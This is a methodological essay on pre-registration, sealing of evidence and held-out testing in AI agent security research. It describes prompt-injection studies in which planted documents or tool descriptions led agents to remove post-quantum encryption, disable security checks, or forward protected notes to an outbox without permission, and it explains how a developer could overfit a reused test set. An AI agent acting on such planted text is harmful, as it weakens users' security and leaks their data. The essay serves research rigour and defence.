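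Han had an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1 model read a document and edit the settings. In 40 runs, the document was a compatibility note that warned that the hybrid caused connection failures with older software and recommended an older method until a fix arrived. In another 40, it was a neutral document of the same length and style that made no recommendation. The agent removed the hybrid in every run with the note and in none with the neutral document.

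These runs used simulated settings. On a real settings file, with a published attack detector switched on, the agent removed the hybrid in 20 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it. The server software checked whether the edited file was valid and still offered the hybrid. If the agent broke the file, Han counted the run as neither a successful attack nor a successful defense. Han describes the real-file results as screening because they cover one type of file, with 20 runs per condition.

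Luck cannot explain a result of 40 against 0, whether or not the study was registered. The registration addresses the worry that Han might have tried many comparisons and kept the most striking. Such a search would have been easy, since the whole project comprised 21,940 runs and cost $143.19, less than a cent per run. Han froze the hypotheses, the number of runs per condition, the decision rules and the analysis before each confirmatory study. Han also disclosed the pilots and used different random seeds for the confirmatory runs.

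Even so, the result applies only to this note and this model. Han varied the form of the advice, and the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with plain prose, 5 of 20 with an indirect hint and 1 of 20 with a list of line-by-line edits. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 kept the hybrid in all 30 runs, but disabled a different security check in all 20 runs of another experiment.

Han writes that registration repeatedly changed the paper's conclusions. Han reports that controls fixed in advance falsified a classification of stealthy attacks, a proposed mechanism by which defenses that list forbidden changes displace harm, and an earlier version of a claim about differences between defenses.

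Another registered control tested whether agents damage settings even without an attacker. Han gave the agent ordinary maintenance requests, such as simplifying the file or making it work with older software. Han had decided beforehand to interpret the test only if the agent made at most 1 removal in 20 runs when it only reviewed the file. Ordinary requests would count as a cause of removals only if one of them produced at least 4 in 20 runs.

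The review condition produced no removals, and no request produced more than two. Without the threshold, an author might have presented those two removals as a finding. Han had also predicted that asking the agent to modernize the file would lead it to delete the hybrid because its name looks nonstandard, but this happened in none of 20 runs.

With a second version of the test included, the agent removed the hybrid in 5 of 180 runs without an attacker (2.8%). Han still labels this baseline exploratory. Twenty runs per request are too few to distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 20%, so the baseline limits how large the problem could be but does not rule it out.

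### When a study departs from its plan

An amendment that researchers file before the runs it covers becomes part of the plan. A change made once data exist is harder to judge, because readers need to know whether the results could have influenced it and whether it could have altered the conclusion. Han lists four departures from procedure, which differ on both points.

Three of them concern a study in which agents changed a web server's encryption preferences. Each request gave either processing load or failed connections from older software as the reason for the change. Han compared how often each reason led to settings that gave only some users the hybrid. This happened in 33 of 90 runs when the reason was processing load and in 11 of 90 when it was failed connections.

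Han amended the plan during this study, and 6 of its 720 runs still had the old version's identifier. Dropping the two affected pairs from the main comparison changed the difference only from 24.4 to 25.0 percentage points. Han also replaced the registered confidence interval of 15.9 to 26.3 points with a wider one of 15.0 to 33.8, because the registered method ignored part of the random variation. The new interval made the result look less precise, and Han published both, which reduces the suspicion that changing a statistical method after the fact invites.

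In another experiment, Han tested whether agents would disable the step that verifies a software release's digital signature. An automatic audit excluded all 120 runs because it misclassified a harmless line in the starting file as a forbidden action. Han corrected the audit only after the runs had finished. Anyone can demonstrate the fault on the starting file alone, which contains no agent output, and the correction restored every run, so Han could not pick favorable ones. Han acknowledges that the change was still made after the data existed.

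In the web-server study, Han also discarded a batch of 345 runs because the provider might have switched between model versions partway through. Discarding data after collecting it can hide an unwelcome result. Han left these runs in the released files, so other researchers can check whether including them would change the results.

Han also missed a planned sample size. The plan required at least 100 legitimate changes to server settings from real projects, to measure how often a proposed checker would wrongly flag such changes. Han searched 3,145 recorded changes and found only 30 usable ones, so Han reported no false-alarm rate.

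The minimum was meant to make the estimate of the false-alarm rate precise enough. A checker with a true false-alarm rate of 9.5% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 30 legitimate changes. With 100 changes, a checker would have that same chance if its true rate were 3%. Han could have kept adding projects until the total reached 100, which would have been harmless if the plan had provided for it and nobody had looked at the checker's results in the meantime. A shortfall makes an estimate less precise, but it doesn't introduce bias if its cause is unrelated to the outcomes.

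Exclusions are riskier, because the excluded cases may be the ones where a method does badly. In the single-author preprint *The Fly That Stopped*, Moutesidis (2026) tested a scheduler meant to keep an automated security tester from repeating its actions. A registered pilot led to two confirmatory stages. The first located the effect in runs that used up their whole budget, and Moutesidis chose fresh targets for the second based on that finding.

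The second stage planned for ten targets but excluded two that produced many errors. The scheduler reduced repetition on six of the other eight and tied on two, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or 0.016. If it had done worse on both excluded targets, p would have been 37/256, or 0.14. Moutesidis rightly limits the claim to measurable targets. Registration also cannot show which part of the scheduler helped, since the test compared two complete schedulers.

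### A primary endpoint and a later estimate

Unplanned analyses are often useful, but they carry less weight than planned ones. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 participants to study whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. On the primary endpoint, the outcome designated as the trial's main test, 5.2% of participants with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In a post-hoc analysis, one devised after seeing the data, the estimated benefit of AI help was about 1.4-fold.

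If the two groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. The primary result is therefore no evidence of a benefit, but it does not rule one out, because a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8.

With a single designated endpoint, researchers have one main comparison to report, whatever the result. In a post-hoc analysis, they can choose the outcome, the way of combining the data and the statistical model after they know the direction of the results. The estimate of 1.4 may be correct, and it would make a reasonable hypothesis for a new trial with the same measure as its primary endpoint and many more expected successes. But it should not overturn the primary result, and nobody should cite the primary result as proof that AI gives novices no help.

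### Plans that nobody has carried out

A plan records what someone intends to test, so it is not evidence that the system works. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, describes Praxa, software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, carries the action out and checks its effect. Creadore has frozen the plans for confirmatory tests of open questions, such as whether Praxa prevents unauthorized actions under attack without making the agent much less useful. He calls such questions "protocol targets, not evaluated hypotheses".

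In the completed pilot, an agent passed 17 of 36 trials with an added reliability layer and 17 of 36 without it, which gives no reason to assume success. The layer also increased the amount of text the model read by 37% and the amount it wrote by 51%.

Tantular Cyber is a program that scans code for vulnerabilities and can use a small language model to explain them. Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to improve the explanations in cycles and have published the protocol for the first one. Their main hypothesis is that more explanations will stick to the evidence the model was shown. The scanner's findings must stay identical, results on the safety checks must not get worse overall, and they will report an inconclusive result as inconclusive.

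The cycle has not been run. An independent evaluator is to set the required size of the improvement when the plan is frozen, and until then nobody can say which result would count as success.

The same authors give an example of a rule fixed in advance and then applied to data. They had decided to adopt a change to the model's prompt only if it did no worse on safety, lost at most one case on any other check, caused no more errors and ran at least 10% faster. A shorter prompt raised the share of explanations grounded in the evidence from 56% to 72%. But it made the suggested fixes worse in 12 cases and better in none, so they rejected it.

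An unused plan still has some value because it lets readers see that a result is missing. If Creadore, or Ghifiardi and Rachman, never report the tests they announced, readers can ask why.

### Objections to pre-registration

Nothing prevents a researcher from registering an experiment after running it. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates with two hypotheses about a group of soldiers. He looks at the soldiers, sees that only one hypothesis fits and registers that one. His registration then contains no prediction, and nobody learns that the other one failed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that dishonest researchers could do this, or file several plans and later show only one.

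Vaccaro replies that pilot histories, attestations and shared raw outputs make it riskier to run an experiment secretly and then pre-register it. These measures probably work better against carelessness than dishonesty. The problem is worse in studies of AI agents than in clinical trials, because a complete agent study may take an afternoon. A timestamp can show when someone filed a plan, but not whether anyone had already run the experiment.

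Data that the researcher could not have seen offer better protection. The mail guard's developer cannot tune her plan to 120 scenarios that her colleague has not yet written. The skeptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue objects that requiring unseen data would allow only one registered study per dataset. That limit matters in fields that share a few expensive datasets. Security testers can usually write new attacks, though good ones take work.

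Vaccaro thinks the low cost of these experiments makes registration more necessary, because it makes it easier to search for a favorable result. She is answering Horton and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the benefit of registration is hard to see when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She points out that combining published studies in a meta-analysis also costs little, and that researchers who do meta-analyses widely endorse registration.

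Horton and colleagues are right that when an experiment costs little to run, other people can afford to repeat it. But they would have to vary the prompts, models and attacks to show that the reported result was selected, and few reviewers have time to do that.

A more serious worry is that registration discourages exploration. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. The usual reply is that researchers may still explore as long as they label it as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues add that researchers should be free to reclassify a confirmatory study as exploratory when it takes an unexpected turn. They argue that researchers who can openly change their hypothesis have less reason to search for datasets that support the old one.

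This reply deals with the rules but not with the incentives. If registration becomes a mark of prestige, as the skeptic in the dialogue fears, supervisors may steer students toward safe, predictable tests. To prevent that, journals and conferences would have to accept good exploratory work as exploratory. But registration need not stop researchers from noticing unexpected results. In *Nothing Breaks*, the predicted mechanism failed, but Han noticed removals in response to requests that stressed performance, which suggests a hypothesis for another study.

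Registration also cannot fix a weak theory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report this objection from Szollosi and colleagues (2020), who argue that greater transparency does not by itself improve scientific reasoning. This is correct, and it applies to bad measures too. Ghifiardi and Rachman's figure of 72% left out the 8 of 80 explanations that cited no evidence. Counting these as failures reduces it to 65%. A model could therefore raise its score by citing less evidence, and registering the plan would not have prevented this.

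Han had a similar problem with a fixed list of phrases for detecting whether agents' reports admitted the security damage. The list matched none of 150 reports, but it missed the sentence "post-quantum protection is lost", so Han treats the zero only as a lower bound on how often agents disclosed the damage. Freezing the list prevented Han from adjusting it to suit the results but did not make the list accurate. Registered reports can help because reviewers see the measure while researchers can still replace it.

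A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it, and a test can be severe without being registered. Han also connected real client programs to servers and recorded which encryption method each pair agreed on. No AI model was involved, and anyone who repeats these tests with the same settings should get the same outcome. Han registered some of them, but a skeptical reader can check the results without relying on the registration.

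A registered test can also be weak. The mail guard's developer could register the claim that at least one of the 120 attacks will fail with the guard on, and a useless guard would almost certainly pass. Readers therefore still have to judge the test itself, and the registration helps by showing them which choices the developer made before the data existed. She could run an equally severe test from a plan in a private notebook, but readers would have to take her word for what the plan said.

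## What sealing raw evidence proves and what it leaves unchanged

Sealing can replace trust in an author's word with a check that anyone can run. Authors can seal plans, logs, code and results, and in some recent studies they have sealed all four. How much a seal adds depends on what it covers and when the author made it.

### How five kinds of seal work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in a log gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the developer emails a colleague the hash of her logs in March and publishes the logs in June. The colleague can hash the published logs, and if the hashes match, the content has not changed since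 March. This works only because the colleague already has the original hash. If the developer had kept it to herself, she could have edited a log and computed a new hash in a second.

Git, a program that developers use to track versions of their files, extends this to a whole project. Each commit combines a snapshot of the files with a name, a date and the hash of the previous commit, and git hashes all of it together. Each commit's hash therefore depends on all the history before it, which proves the order of the versions in that chain. The name and date prove little, because the developer can set both as she likes. She can also rewrite the history into a new chain, and others will notice only if they kept a hash from the old one.

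A developer who wants a date that others can trust needs a timestamp from a third party. RFC 3161 is an internet standard for getting one. She sends the hash of her file to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. Anyone can check the signature against the authority's public certificate. A valid signature proves that a file with this hash existed by the stated time. The authority never sees the file, so it cannot vouch for what the file contains or who wrote it. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, dates hashes by anchoring them in the Bitcoin blockchain.

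A timestamp is useless if the file gets lost. When a developer deposits the file in an archive such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or Zenodo, the archive stores a copy, records the date and links the deposit to her account. If the deposit is public, anyone can read the file from that day on. The proof of when the file was deposited, and by whom, depends on the archive's record-keeping.

The last tool is a signature from a third party. A signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A developer who signs her own logs ties them to her key, but she could also sign edited logs. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, therefore want an independent service to hold the key. Their program, K-Veritas, launches the author's experiment, records what it prints, hashes the source code,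 and measures processor and memory use every second. At the end it hashes the whole record with SHA-256, and the service signs that hash.

The signature ties the reported numbers to a record of one run. But the service receives only the 64-character hash, so it can't check whether the record is accurate. The record's accuracy depends on a program running on the author's computer, and Keita and Homan concede that someone who tampers with the operating system can feed that program false measurements.

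Each tool leaves something open about content, time and origin:

| Seal | Unproved about content | Unproved about time | Unproved about origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | Whether the content is true | When the file came into being | Who made it |
| Git commit | Whether the author rewrote the history before sharing it | The real date | Whether the stated name is genuine |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | Whether the author also stamped rival versions | How old the file already was | Who wrote it |
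| Archive deposit | Whether the author left files out | What the author had seen before the deposit | Whether the account holder produced the data |
| Third-party signature on a run | Whether the test was well designed | What the author had tried before the run | Whether the recording software worked honestly |

### Why a later seal does not upgrade the evidence

Suppose the mail guard's developer hashes the logs of her 40 development pairs, gets a timestamp, deposits everything and has a third party sign it. By then she has made every choice that matters, and the attacks have already shaped the guard's rules, so sealing the logs cannot change which choices the data influenced.

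Evidence is confirmatory because these choices came before the data, not because the record can't be altered afterwards. Ten useless guards had about an 8% chance of producing at least one result as good as 12 successes in 40. Sealing the logs of all ten would not have changed that chance.

A reader of her paper may doubt both that the counts are genuine and that the guard would do as well against new attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose the guard either cuts the attack success rate by 15 percentage points or does nothing. A reader thinks there is a 95% chance that the logs are genuine. He gives the guard a 60% chance of working if they are and a 30% chance if they are not, so overall he gives it 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 58.5%. A perfect seal would remove his doubt about the logs and raise this to 60%, but further seals would not raise it any more.

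The registered test on 120 new scenarios could move him much further. If the guard works, the test has about an 80% chance of a significant result in its favor. If the guard is useless, the chance is at most 2.5%. After a favorable result, the reader's estimate would be

0.60 × 0.80 / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.025) ≈ 98%.

If the developer sealed every development run and not just the last ones, readers could see all 14 versions and allow for luck in the search. This would not correct for rules that fit only these 40 attacks, and it would work only if no run were left unsealed.

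### Counting the runs an author leaves out

Keita and Homan discuss this requirement as selective reporting. A signature covers one run at a time, so an author with ten signed runs could publish the best and leave out the rest. Their remedy is run anchoring, in which K-Veritas registers every run with the signing service when it ends, even if the run failed or the author interrupted it. The signed report then gives the number of runs and the number the author kept. In one published record, for the training of a small language model, the report lists one run, which was kept, and no failed or interrupted runs. If the mail guard's developer tested ten guards this way, readers would see ten runs and could apply the stricter threshold of 0.05 / 10.

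Run anchoring counts only runs started through K-Veritas. The developer could test ten guards without it, pick the best and run that one again with K-Veritas, and the report would correctly list a single run. Keita and Homan acknowledge this gap and write that pre-registration narrows it further, but they do not claim that run anchoring and pre-registration together close it.

The observed rerun still offers some protection, because a guard that was only lucky would probably do worse the second time. The developer would then have to repeat the observed run until the guard did well again, and each repetition would add to the count. She could avoid this by running the model on her own machine with a fixed random seed, since the rerun could then reproduce the lucky result exactly. A script that tests ten guards and prints only the best result would also count as one run, though a careful reader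 might find the loop in the sealed source code.

K-Veritas also compares the results with the activity of the author's hardware, to catch scripts that print invented numbers. The graphics processor peaked at 99% use during the training run, which took 2 hours and 23 minutes. The record of another evaluation, which took 1.8 seconds, contains eight measurements and no graphics activity, too little to judge according to its report. Many agent tests would probably produce similarly sparse records, because a hosted model runs on the provider's machines.

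Keita and Homan present pre-registration and signed runs as complements. A signed run can prove that the reported numbers came from a real run, which a plan can't, but it doesn't prove that the author planned the run. The first limitation they list is that verifying the numbers doesn't make up for poor experimental controls.

### Sealing before the test

The same hash and timestamp can support a confirmatory claim if the author applies them to the plan before the data exist, because they then show that the choices came first. Three recent preprints from outside security did this in different ways, and each states where its procedure falls short.

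The most elaborate example is a single-author study of how language models turn psychological theories into programs. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) asked whether two models produce more similar programs when a theory is written as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan with an RFC 3161 timestamp and OpenTimestamps. A random draw then decided which version of the text went into which slot of the experiment. The draw used a public service from NIST, the American standards institute, which publishes a new random number every minute, and the plan specified which future number would count.

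Panossian computed the assignment by hashing the plan's seal together with the random number. Any change to the plan after the draw would have changed both its seal and the assignment.

The plan required all 108 evaluations to come out favorably for the hypothesis to count as supported. Only 19 did, so Panossian reports that it was not supported. One measure moved in the predicted direction and stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests. But under the second registered way of scaling the responses, the effect was about ten times smaller and fell below the registered minimum. Without the sealed rule, an author could easily have presented this measure as the main result.

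The sealing procedure caused a deviation from the registered plan. Before each run, the software checked the stored timestamp files, and in three cases this check took too long and stopped the run. Panossian repeated those runs, which broke a registered limit of one attempt each. Read literally, the registered rules seem to make that half of the study invalid. Panossian treats the limit as bookkeeping and counts the stage as valid, because the fault occurred before the software read any data from the sample. The hypothesis gets no support under either reading, but the choice between them would have mattered a lot if the results had been favorable.

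Panossian also discloses three abandoned sealing episodes before the final one. The timestamp on the final plan would not have revealed them. It matters whether the author had seen any outcomes when abandoning a seal. Panossian states that an earlier version of the apparatus had failed and that no one had looked at outcomes, but readers have to rely on the author's account for this.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied agents that inherit notes from earlier work. One of six notes contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn, and the agent could check the sources of only two notes before deciding. When agents chose which two to check, they followed the current record in 34 of 150 runs. When the experimenter made sure the outdated note was one of the two, they followed it in 145 of 150.

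Nakayashiki hashed and timestamped the plan before these runs but deposited it on OSF only afterwards. The deposited files match the earlier hash, so readers can verify that this plan came first. Nakayashiki still writes that this was "not a preregistration", and the caution is justified. If the results had been disappointing, the author could have kept the plan private and nobody outside would have known about it. A public deposit before the runs would have made the plan visible whatever the results.

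Nakayashiki deposited the plans for later experiments before running them. One repeated the main comparison and gave 24 of 150 against 145 of 150, a difference of 80.7 percentage points. The original difference was 74.0 points. So the late deposit had not produced a misleading result, but readers could learn this only from the new experiment.

Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. In another of Nakayashiki's experiments, agents had to decide whether to switch to a new supplier. According to the frozen text, the supply contract would expire in three days, but a source record listed six weeks for bringing the new supplier in. Even among agents that had seen the current record, 20 did not switch, and 17 of these cited the deadline. Nakayashiki corrected only that sentence and ran the test again from a plan deposited in advance. The difference was 61.3 points in the original test and 73.3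 points in the new one, and the paper reports both without averaging them.

An author can also seal the answers to a test. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) examined whether language models improve their answers by revising them, and whether it helps to accept a revision only when the model's confidence in its first answer is below some threshold. They encrypted the correct answers to half the questions, chose the threshold on the other half, froze it and then decrypted the answers. Encryption hid the answers while the researchers were still making choices, which a hash could not have done because it leaves the file readable.

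The most promising case was one model that seemed to have some room for improvement on trivia questions in an exploratory analysis, where the researchers picked the best of five confidence measures. When they fixed the measure in advance and applied the frozen threshold to the encrypted half, the gain was half a percentage point, with no significant advantage over accepting revisions at random.

Chen and colleagues call the encryption a safeguard against their own temptation to peek. It gives outsiders less assurance, because the team decrypted the evidence itself. The researchers also froze their design in git before generating any real data, but they never posted it publicly, and they added new analyses after seeing a first set of results. They state that the project was not formally preregistered and describe its better-protected parts as "specification-before-data evidence", which is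 a more informative label than "pre-registered" or "exploratory".

### A sealed campaign with a faulty grader

An author can freeze and hash everything and still measure the wrong thing. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (August 2026), two researchers audited their own earlier security tests. Those tests gave agents simulated tools for looking up the weather, checking an inventory, reading an internal note and writing to an outbox. The attacker controlled only the text that presented the tools to the agent. This text was ordinary in the clean condition. In the two poisoned conditions, it included an instruction to forward everything the agent read to the outbox, placed either in a tool's description or in a general summary of the available tools.

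The researchers kept excellent records, including the prompt, the model's raw output, the tool calls and the grader's evidence for every attempt, with hashes for all of them. Across 10,200 rows, the attacks appeared to succeed only under the poisoned conditions.

In the audit, the researchers first compared hashes and found that the 10,200 rows contained only 180 different requests, each replayed between 11 and 162 times with identical results. The 180 requests combined 15 basic tasks, three versions of the tool text and four models. Treating every row as an independent observation would make confidence intervals about 7.5 times narrower than using the 180 requests (√(10,200 / 180) ≈ 7.5), and even those requests are not fully independent because they share tasks.

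The hashes also showed that some treatments were never applied. The plan included attack texts from outside sources, but none were given to a model. The data had labels for various defenses, but the prompts under those labels were identical. The campaign therefore provides no evidence about any defense, although a table of results by defense would have been easy to produce.

The worst fault was in the grader, the program that turned each record into an outcome. It classed every run in the clean condition as harmless, whatever the agent did. In a poisoned condition, it recorded a successful attack whenever the agent had used at least two tools, even if the user had asked for exactly those two steps. The scoring rule therefore produced part of the difference between the clean and poisoned conditions.

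This is treatment leakage, in which information about the experimental condition gets into the measurement of the outcome. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* proposes a simple check for it, the treatment-invariance test. Call the record of what the agent did B. It includes the tool calls, what the user had authorized and where the data went. Call the condition T and the grading rule f. The rule passes if

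f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

for every record B and every pair of conditions. In practice, a researcher takes a finished run, changes only the label of its condition and grades it again. If the outcome changes, the rule does not measure behavior alone. The old grader failed on an ordinary two-step task, which it classed as harmless with a clean label and as a successful attack with a poisoned one. Across the campaign, switching off the flag and changing nothing else removed 31 successful attacks.

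The mail guard's developer could run this test in a few minutes. She would relabel a "guard off" log as "guard on", score it again and check that the result stays the same. Her rule should pass, since it looks only for the forbidden action in the server's log. But the test can miss indirect leaks. If her script also used the number of passages removed from each message, the score could depend on the condition through that number, and swapping the label would not reveal it. Passing the test also does not prove that the rule measures the right thing.

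The campaign's software tests had all passed before the audit. One of them checked that the grader recorded a success when the flag was true and the agent had used two tools, so it repeated the grader's wrong assumption. The two researchers write that their careful records "made the error exactly reproducible."

They then wrote a new grading rule that does not use the condition and applied it to the stored records. Of the 70 requests the old grader had labeled as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, 58 were tasks the agent had completed as authorized. Ten more were unusable because the model's output did not meet the required format, one was an ordinary failure, and one remained an attempted hijack. The old grader had also recorded four transfers of protected data, three of which remained after regrading.

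In each of the three, the agent read the internal note, as it was allowed to, and then wrote the full text to the outbox without permission. The researchers confirmed this by checking that the note and the outgoing message had the same hash. With the clean tool text, the agent did only what the user had authorized. In the remaining hijack case, the agent looked up the weather and forwarded the result to an outside reviewer without permission, but sent no protected data.

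Each transfer proves that the failure is possible, no matter when anyone wrote the grading rule. Estimating a failure rate would take much more evidence. All four cases came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the three transfers came from two scenarios. The output was unusable in 84 of the 180 requests, including all 45 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. These requests are not evidence of resistance, because nobody can tell what the agent would have done.

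The corrected results are also not confirmatory, because the researchers wrote the new rule after the data existed. They describe it as post hoc. They froze the rule before counting outcomes by condition, which limits how far they could have adjusted it toward a particular result. Two reviewers who could not see the conditions then classified the 96 usable requests. They agreed with each other every time and with the new rule in all but four cases. In one of those four, they counted the forwarded weather message as a successful attack, so the corrected total is zero or one successes, depending on the definition. To test how often such attacks work, researchers would have to apply a fixed rule to new runs.

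### What the records made possible

Without the stored records, nobody could have corrected the 58 labels. With only a spreadsheet of outcomes, the researchers might have found the flaw in the grader's code, but they could not have worked out what the agents had done. Keeping the raw data contributed more to the correction than hashing it did. The hashes proved that the records were the originals and made it easy to find the duplicates and the attack texts that never arrived.

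Recomputation also helped Chen and colleagues after one of them found a programming error that had made a statistical model appear to fit the data almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.999. The team reran the analysis on its stored data and got values between 0.898 and 0.985. The section's main conclusion did not depend on the fit, but without the correction, readers would have trusted the method too much.

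Seals also make fraud harder. Keita and Homan point out that an author who wants to invent results today needs only a text editor. With signed runs, the author would have to carry out a real computation or break into the recording system. An honest author can also answer an accusation of tampering by pointing to a hash that someone else has held since before the dispute. Seals are worth having even for development evidence, as long as nobody presents that evidence as anything more.

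Security conferences have tried to encourage recomputation through artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check whether a paper's code and data are available, documented and usable. Olszewski and colleagues (2023), cited by Keita and Homan, studied nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences over a decade. Only 40% of the papers came with such material, and 44% of what was available ran successfully, so about 18% of all the papers had working code. Neither availability nor function showed a statistically significant improvement after the conferences introduced evaluation committees. The committees may still have caught faults in individual papers, but any general improvement was too small or too uneven for the study to detect.

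Artifact evaluation is usually voluntary, and most conferences do it after accepting a paper, so it doesn't affect acceptance. Evaluators check only that the code can produce results, which may differ from those in the paper. Even a perfect rerun would not have caught the faulty grader, because the grader would have returned the same wrong labels for all 10,200 rows.

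## How held-out tests work and how reuse weakens them

Even with careful records and a correct grader, a tester still has results only on old cases. A held-out set supplies new ones, but she has to decide how they should differ from the old ones. The 120 scenarios that a colleague wrote for the mail guard contain new attacks but run on the same model and mail program, so a good result would be little evidence about other models or programs.

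| Kept out of development | Example for the mail guard | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests to plan a trip, when all earlier ones asked for summaries | The guard works for other user requests |
| Attack families | Every attack that poses as a calendar invitation | The guard works against kinds of attack its developer never saw |
| Models | The same scenarios with another company's model | The guard also protects other models |
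| Environments | A chat service instead of an inbox | The guard works outside the original setting |
| Later periods | Attacks that people reported after the developer froze the guard | The guard kept working as attacks changed over that period |

*HydroJEV*, a study of alarms in simulated water networks, shows how much the choice of held-out data matters. The AI sorts alarms into cyber-attacks, physical faults and two harmless causes, and is scored from 0 to 1, averaged over the four causes. For comparison, the study also trained an ordinary classifier on 200 labeled alarms. This classifier averaged 0.91 on new alarms of the types it had learned, but 0.69 on types from new families. When it was retrained without the type it would be tested on, it scored between 0.23 and 0.26, about as well as guessing. All of these alarms were held out, but someone who saw only the 0.91 would badly overestimate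 how well the classifier handles a new kind of attack.

### Why a random split of similar attacks tests little

Suppose the mail guard's developer had made her 40 scenarios by writing eight basic attacks and rewording each into five versions. She then randomly assigned 20 scenarios to a test half and developed the guard on the rest. A basic attack would be completely new to the guard only if all five versions were in the test half, which has about a 2.4% chance of happening. In about 82% of random splits, every attack in the test half would have another version in the development half. If she wrote a rule for the phrase "the administrator has already approved this", the rule would also catch the reworded version. The test half would then mainly measure whether the guard recognizes paraphrases.

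She should instead assign whole attacks to each set, for example six to development and two to the test. Two basic attacks are too few for the test, so she needs to add new ones rather than more paraphrases of the same two.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the difference for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It combined 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. It then compared ordinary cross-validation, where random parts of all the data take turns as the test set, with leaving out one whole dataset at a time. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher under cross-validation than when whole datasets were left out.

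One reason is that datasets have recognizable styles. A separate classifier reached 96.6% at naming the dataset a prompt came from. If a dataset consists mostly of attacks, a classifier can detect them by recognizing the dataset's style, but only while the test prompts come from the same dataset. Some of the gap probably has another cause, since a new dataset may also be harder.

Splitting the data by source avoids the problem but makes the test set less convenient. For example, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained a detector of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) on four collections and tested it on five others whose attacks differ in wording and structure.

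### From the split to retirement

Researchers should split the data before development starts and keep cases that resemble each other on the same side of the split. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an unusually complete example of the whole procedure, though its subject is physics. It examines whether neural networks that learn to predict fluid flow organize what they learn around physical quantities. Modgil split the simulated flows by run, not by frame, because neighboring frames are almost identical.

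Next, the tester restricts access to the tests. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, had an AI coding agent build a booking system for tennis courts and scored it with 221 hidden tests. The agent never saw the tests, the scoring rules or the time limits. It failed 50 tests when the specification contained no explicit security requirements, 42 with a general security standard and 36 with requirements written for this application. If the agent could have read the tests, it might have written code to pass them one by one. The people who write the agent's instructions should not see the tests either, since they can tailor the instructions to the tests.

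A researcher who works alone has nobody else to control access to the test data. In two of three studies, Modgil's software loaded the test data only for the frozen evaluation script, and only if the registered plan was in the project's history, unmodified. Modgil could have removed this check at any time, so, like encrypting the answers, it mainly protects an honest author against accidents and temptation.

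The tester then freezes everything that can affect the result, including the guard, the prompts, the grading rule and the analysis code. Modgil also published the hash of every trained network before opening the data. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) used a test program that will not start if a frozen file has changed.

The script then opens the test set once. If it crashed halfway through, researchers would have to decide whether to allow a second run, so it makes sense to rehearse on development data, as Modgil did before the first study's single test run.

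Modgil reports every result, including misses, and labels each finding as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. One study required at least four of five newly trained networks to develop a certain adjustable feature. Three did, and Modgil reported a miss instead of lowering the threshold.

Finally, the tester retires the set, which counts as development data from then on.

### What repeated looks cost

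Retiring a set after one use is expensive, so it is worth knowing what a second or a hundredth look costs. Let n be the number of test cases and k the number of questions, where a question has the form "what share of these cases does this guard handle correctly?" Assume that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one answer misses the true share by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). If the tester fixed all k questions before seeing any data, the chance that at least one answer misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

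t = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 120 cases, the error bound is 12.4 percentage points for one question, 18.6 for 100 questions and 23.2 for 10,000. For k questions and n cases, the bound grows as √(log k / n), the rate that *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) also states, so it rises very slowly with k. Someone who writes down a long list of guards beforehand can therefore test them all on one set with a modest increase in the bound.

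The argument fails if a question depends on earlier answers, because the list of questions is then no longer independent of the data. In the worst case the error grows as √(k / n).

An invented example shows how reuse weakens a held-out test. A server holds 1,000 messages, half of which contain hidden instructions, and reveals only the accuracy of each detector that a developer submits. She submits 100 detectors that label every message by coin toss. Their accuracies scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best detector on this fixed list will reach about 54% by chance.

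But she can do better by reversing every detector that scored below 50%, so that each agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and letting all 100 vote on each message. The majority vote will score about 60% on these messages and 50% on any others. Only this final submission depended on earlier scores, and the developer never saw a label. With 400 coin-toss detectors, the vote would score about 69% on the same messages.

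*The Ladder* (2015) examined this danger in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see a score for each. Under the usual scoring method, the error can grow with the square root of the number of entries, and a deliberate attack quickly made the public scores unreliable. Few developers intend such an attack. If a developer makes ten sensible changes to a guard and checks each one on the same test set, the error will be far smaller than the worst case, but measuring it requires a new test set.

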